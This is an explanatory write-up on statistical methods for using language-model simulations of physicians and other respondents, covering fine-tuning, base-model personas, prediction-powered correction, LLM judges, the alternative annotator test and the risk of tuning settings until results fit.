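Suppose a developer wants to know what share of physicians approve of a chatbot's reply, but can afford to ask only 100 of them. A language model could simulate thousands more for almost nothing. The developer could use the 100 real answers to improve the simulation, such as by training the model on them, or leave the model unchanged and use the answers to measure its error and subtract that from the simulated result. Hullman and colleagues argue that improving a simulator is useful for exploring ideas, but that only correcting its output gives the statistical guarantees researchers expect of a final result.

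### Training on human answers

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B. Distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, for the simulated and real distributions to match (0 is a perfect match). Closeness to individuals would be 100% if every simulated answer equalled the real person's.

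| Model | Distance from the human distribution | Closeness to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o shown five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2% |

Training brought Qwen's simulated distributions 26% closer to the human ones, and LLaMA3-8B's 30% closer. The trained Qwen model beat GPT-4o by 13%, but by only 6% when GPT-4o saw a few example answers. It matched individuals less well than before training, as expected when a model stops giving everyone a typical answer.

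Human answers from the same experiment helped far more. When Kolluri and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on some of an experiment's conditions and tested it on the others, the distance fell by 71%. For new questions in the same experiment, it fell by 49%. The benefit levelled off when the model learned from about 10% of participants, or roughly 190 people per experiment. But the model learned from 170 experiments at once, so this doesn't show that 190 experts would be enough for a single study.

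SocSci210 is unlikely to help much with simulating experts, because it contains representative samples of Americans, and physicians are well under 1% of American adults. The published example prompt lists traits such as age, income and ideology, but not occupation. Training on the general public could also make simulated experts answer more like lay people, though nobody seems to have checked.

The expert datasets described earlier are much smaller and each covers one kind of task. Bao and colleagues successfully trained a small model on scientists' ratings, which suggests that training on experts' answers can work within a field if thousands of its experts are willing to answer. No study appears to have tested whether training on one profession's answers improves the simulation of another.

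### Starting from a base model

A developer with few human answers could instead use a base model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model already contains a mixture of the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose the text so far implies a 20% chance that the writer is a physician. If physicians would suggest antibiotics 10% of the time and other writers 40%, the model should give the suggestion a probability of 34% (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4). Adding some of a physician's real messages to the prompt makes it more likely that the writer is a physician, so the probability of the suggestion moves toward 10%.

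Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. The base models gave real people's messages about the same probability as their own. The tuned models gave real messages a much lower probability than their own and wrote less varied messages. But the base models sometimes strayed from the subject or from what the person wanted, so the researchers also tried "tandem models", in which a base model writes several messages and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. These had the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity.

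In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) used base models to simulate survey respondents. The models first wrote life stories in reply to requests such as "Tell me about yourself", and Kang matched the stories to the demographics of a real sample. Starting the prompt with one of these stories produced answers closer to Pew Research Center survey responses than other persona methods did.

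These methods need few or no human answers to build a simulation, but the case for them depends on the training text representing the people simulated. Physicians who write online may differ from other physicians. Neither work tested whether a base model distinguishes experts from lay people, and even the best base model did poorly on SimBench. A developer would still need real experts' answers to check whether the simulation is accurate.

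### Correcting the simulation instead

In simulation A from the earlier example, 54% of simulated experts approve of an answer, while the real figure is 40%. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 experts, then asks 100 real experts and also simulates each of those 100 from a description. If 41 of the real experts approve and 55 of their simulated counterparts do, the simulation is 14 points too high in this calibration sample. Subtracting those 14 points from the original 54% gives a corrected estimate of 40%.

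Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general:

estimate = mean of the simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) in the calibration sample

This estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is, because any consistent error appears in both terms and cancels. The quality of the simulation affects only the estimate's precision. With unlimited simulated answers, the first term is known exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

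Let σ² be the variance of the human answers and r their correlation with the simulated ones. If the simulated answers have the same variance, their difference from the human answers has variance 2σ²(1 − r). When r is 0.5, this equals σ², so the estimate is no more precise than the mean of the 100 human answers alone, and when r is lower, it is less precise.

The solution is to give the simulated answers a weight, w, wherever they appear in the formula. If s² is the variance of the simulated answers, the variance that matters is now

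σ² − 2wrσs + w²s²

This is smallest when w is rσ ÷ s, where it equals σ²(1 − r²). With this weight, n human answers combined with the simulation give an estimate as precise as n ÷ (1 − r²) human answers alone.

| Correlation between simulated and human answers | 100 human answers do the work of |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

In practice, adding simulated answers to human ones has helped only a little. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that combined 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas with 10,000 human ones. The resulting estimates were at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions alone. In another project, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, the effective sample size grew by at most 14%. Both results correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. Better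 models might raise the correlation, but people's answers are hard to predict, partly because the same person often answers differently when asked again.

The correlation depends on whether the simulation predicts which experts will approve. If every simulated physician has the same persona prompt, the simulated answers can't reflect the differences between real physicians, so the correlation and the best weight for the simulated answers are both 0.

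### More simulated experts, or other people's answers

Without a correction, adding simulated respondents only makes a wrong answer look more certain. With 10,000 simulated experts, simulation A's 95% confidence interval for the approval rate is 53% to 55%, and with a million it is 53.9% to 54.1%. The real rate, 40%, is outside both ranges because all the simulated experts come from the same model and share its error. A random sample of 12 real experts would typically be off by about 14 points, as much as the simulation is. Any larger random sample would be more accurate, on average, than any number of uncorrected simulated experts.

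The calibration sample also has to come from the group the developer wants to know about. Simulation A is 14 points too high for experts but 14 points too low for lay people. A developer who measured the error on lay people would add 14 points to the simulated rate for experts and get 68%, which doubles the error. A sample with equal numbers of experts and lay people would show an average error of zero, so the developer would make no correction.

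According to Hullman and colleagues, the method assumes that the people in the calibration sample and the people being simulated come from the same population. Researchers can reweight a sample that has the wrong proportions, such as too many young physicians, but reweighting can't help if the sample contains no physicians.

A developer comparing experts with lay people needs a calibration sample of each. Measuring the 30-point gap to within 10 points would take about 130 people per group instead of 173 if the correlation were 0.5 in both groups, and about 166 if it were 0.2. These figures assume that the developer knows the best weight, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same answers. Hullman and colleagues warn that a small sample may not be enough to measure the simulation's bias reliably, while a sample large enough for that may be enough to answer the question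 without the simulation.

### How many items should experts rate?

Correction can reduce the need for human answers more when a model rates texts than when it simulates survey respondents. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica explains in a reply to a reader that people's labels for texts are usually less noisy than their answers in surveys and experiments.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan such a study in two stages. A model first rates every item, then experts rate a random selection. Let H be the number of expert ratings the study would need without a model, N the number of model ratings, and R² the share of the variance in expert ratings that the model predicts. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of expert ratings still needed:

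expert ratings = H(1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × H ÷ N)

If H is 200 and R² is 0.7, the study needs 93 expert ratings with 400 model ratings, or 65 with 2,000. Each additional model rating saves fewer expert ratings than the last, and the number of expert ratings needed can never fall below H(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for difficult expert judgments because it requires a correlation of 0.84. The highest correlation between LLM judges and scientists in Bao and colleagues' study was 0.35. At that correlation, a developer who would otherwise need 200 expert ratings would still need about 178 after collecting 2,000 from a model.

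Disagreement among experts also limits how many human ratings a model can save. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, even a model that perfectly predicts the average expert's rating explains only half the variance in a single expert's ratings (R² = 0.5), because the rest is particular to that expert. The model can at most halve the number of human ratings needed.

The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and small pilots are unreliable. If a pilot of 30 items shows a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be between 0.17 and 0.73. For a study that would need 200 expert ratings without a model, the minimum with one would then be between 94 and 194.

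Experts should rate more of the items on which the model predicts them poorly. Kim gives an example with 1,000 items, where R² is 0.8 for half and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 33 expert ratings on the first half and 61 on the second, or 94 in total. Rating the same share of both halves would take about 101 ratings, only slightly more. The main benefit is therefore avoiding a bad plan, such as one with 150 and 45, which needs 195 ratings for the same precision.

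### Letting models find the difficult items

Disagreement between models can show where experts are likely to disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models follow written instructions to label texts from 14 political science studies. Two specialists for one study and three for another then each labelled the ten texts from their study on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least.

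Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time when the models agreed, but only 60% of the time when the models were divided. The labels were yes or no, so random labels would match 50% of the time. Each figure is based on only about 40 comparisons. The texts also came from the two extremes of model agreement, so the contrast would be smaller for typical texts. But the researchers found the same pattern when they labelled 100 texts per study themselves. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two randomly chosen models disagreed 7.5% of the time on texts that all three researchers labelled the same way and 25% of the time on the others.

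A developer could therefore have several models label everything and send the contested items to experts. If the experts disagree, the developer should check whether the instructions are clear before concluding that they hold different views. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

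Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some items remain debatable. For example, if 480 of 1,000 answers clearly meet a criterion, 320 clearly don't and 200 are debatable, the share that meets it is between 48% and 68%.

Experts should also label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, because models can share a mistake, as they did on some of the statements put to economists, and their agreement would then hide it. When calculating averages, the developer must weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. If experts label half of the contested items and a tenth of the rest, each labelled contested item should count as two and each other labelled item as ten.

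### Can a model replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for developers who want to stop using human annotators for a task once they have checked the model. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It sets aside each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees more with the remaining annotators.

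Suppose a physician does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, and the model does at least as well as the physician on 75%, so the physician leads by 10 points. (The figures total more than 100% because ties count for both.) Because the model is cheaper, the developer decides in advance how large a lead to overlook. Calderon and colleagues suggest allowing 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. The model beats an annotator if the person's lead is statistically significantly smaller than this allowance, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

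Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbots' answers, the task most like preference labelling. The models almost always failed when the allowance was below 5 points and almost always passed when it was above 30. Giving experts a larger allowance may make economic sense, but it also makes them easier to replace. A developer comparing how well a model stands in for experts and for lay people should therefore use the same allowance for both.

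A model scores well on the test by matching the experts' consensus rather than reproducing their disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label, or the average rating on a numerical scale, gets a perfect score. A simulated panel can therefore pass easily even if all its members give the same answer. A model whose answers varied exactly as the experts' do would only tie with them on average, and would pass only because of the test's allowance.

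If only one expert is available, the developer can recruit several non-experts and compare how well they and the model match the expert's labels. For example, one dietitian, three crowdworkers and the model could label the same 100 answers about diet. If the model passes, it is a reasonable alternative to crowdworkers for imitating that dietitian. Passing doesn't show that the model is as good as a second dietitian, or that other dietitians would agree with the first.

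### Trying settings until the results fit

A developer can also make a simulation look accurate by trying many prompts and models and keeping the combination that fits best. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* compares 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people, using nine models with various prompts and settings. Among the real people, belief in a just world had a correlation of 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

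Small changes in settings could ruin a good result. The closest simulation gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Settings that ranked individuals more accurately were, on average, slightly worse at reproducing the correlation.

With only 85 people, the human correlation was uncertain. When the researcher repeatedly split the people into two halves, the halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24, similar to the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the 252 simulations came closer to one half's correlation than the other half's did. The setup that did so most often had received no demographic information, so it could not have been simulating those particular people.

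The same problem affects published findings. When the study repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' work with 66 settings, the correlation between the real and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Developers can guard against this by choosing the settings on one random part of the human answers and testing them on the rest, but expert samples are often too small to split. If a developer used 30 of 100 experts to choose the settings, the standard error of their approval rate would be about 9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to separate good settings from mediocre ones. It is usually better to fix the settings in advance and keep all 100 experts for the correction. A poor choice of settings then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

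### What to collect for each purpose

- For piloting, a developer can start without human answers, using simulated people to find confusing questions or to choose which ideas to test first. But a statistically significant simulated effect means little. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 ideas really worked, those rates would flag 8 good ideas and 75 bad ones. It is safer to rank the ideas by predicted effect and test the best ones on people.
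- For ranking systems, collect results from real users on several systems, including two that the simulation rates almost equally. If the rankings broadly match, the simulation can eliminate weak systems, but people should decide between the finalists. Repeat the check with experts if experts will use the system.
- For estimating a group's view, draw a random calibration sample from that group, fix the settings in advance and correct the result. Measuring a 40% approval rate to within 10 points takes about 92 experts without a simulation, 89 if the correlation is 0.2 and 69 if it is 0.5. If the pilot correlation is close to 0, leave out the simulation.
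- For labelling training data, have at least three experts and three lay raters label the same 50 to 100 random items, then run the alternative annotator test separately for each group. Send experts the items on which models disagree, along with a random sample of the rest. If the reward model should learn how divided experts are, keep every expert's label and don't replace them with the majority's.
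- For validating an oversight method, human judges from the intended group have to do the task with and without the method. If about half of the verdicts are correct, measuring the difference in accuracy to within 10 points takes roughly 190 independent verdicts in each condition. A simulation that correlates with the judges at 0.2 would save fewer than ten of them. With expert judges, include questions that experts sometimes get wrong, because a method can't correct mistakes that nobody makes.
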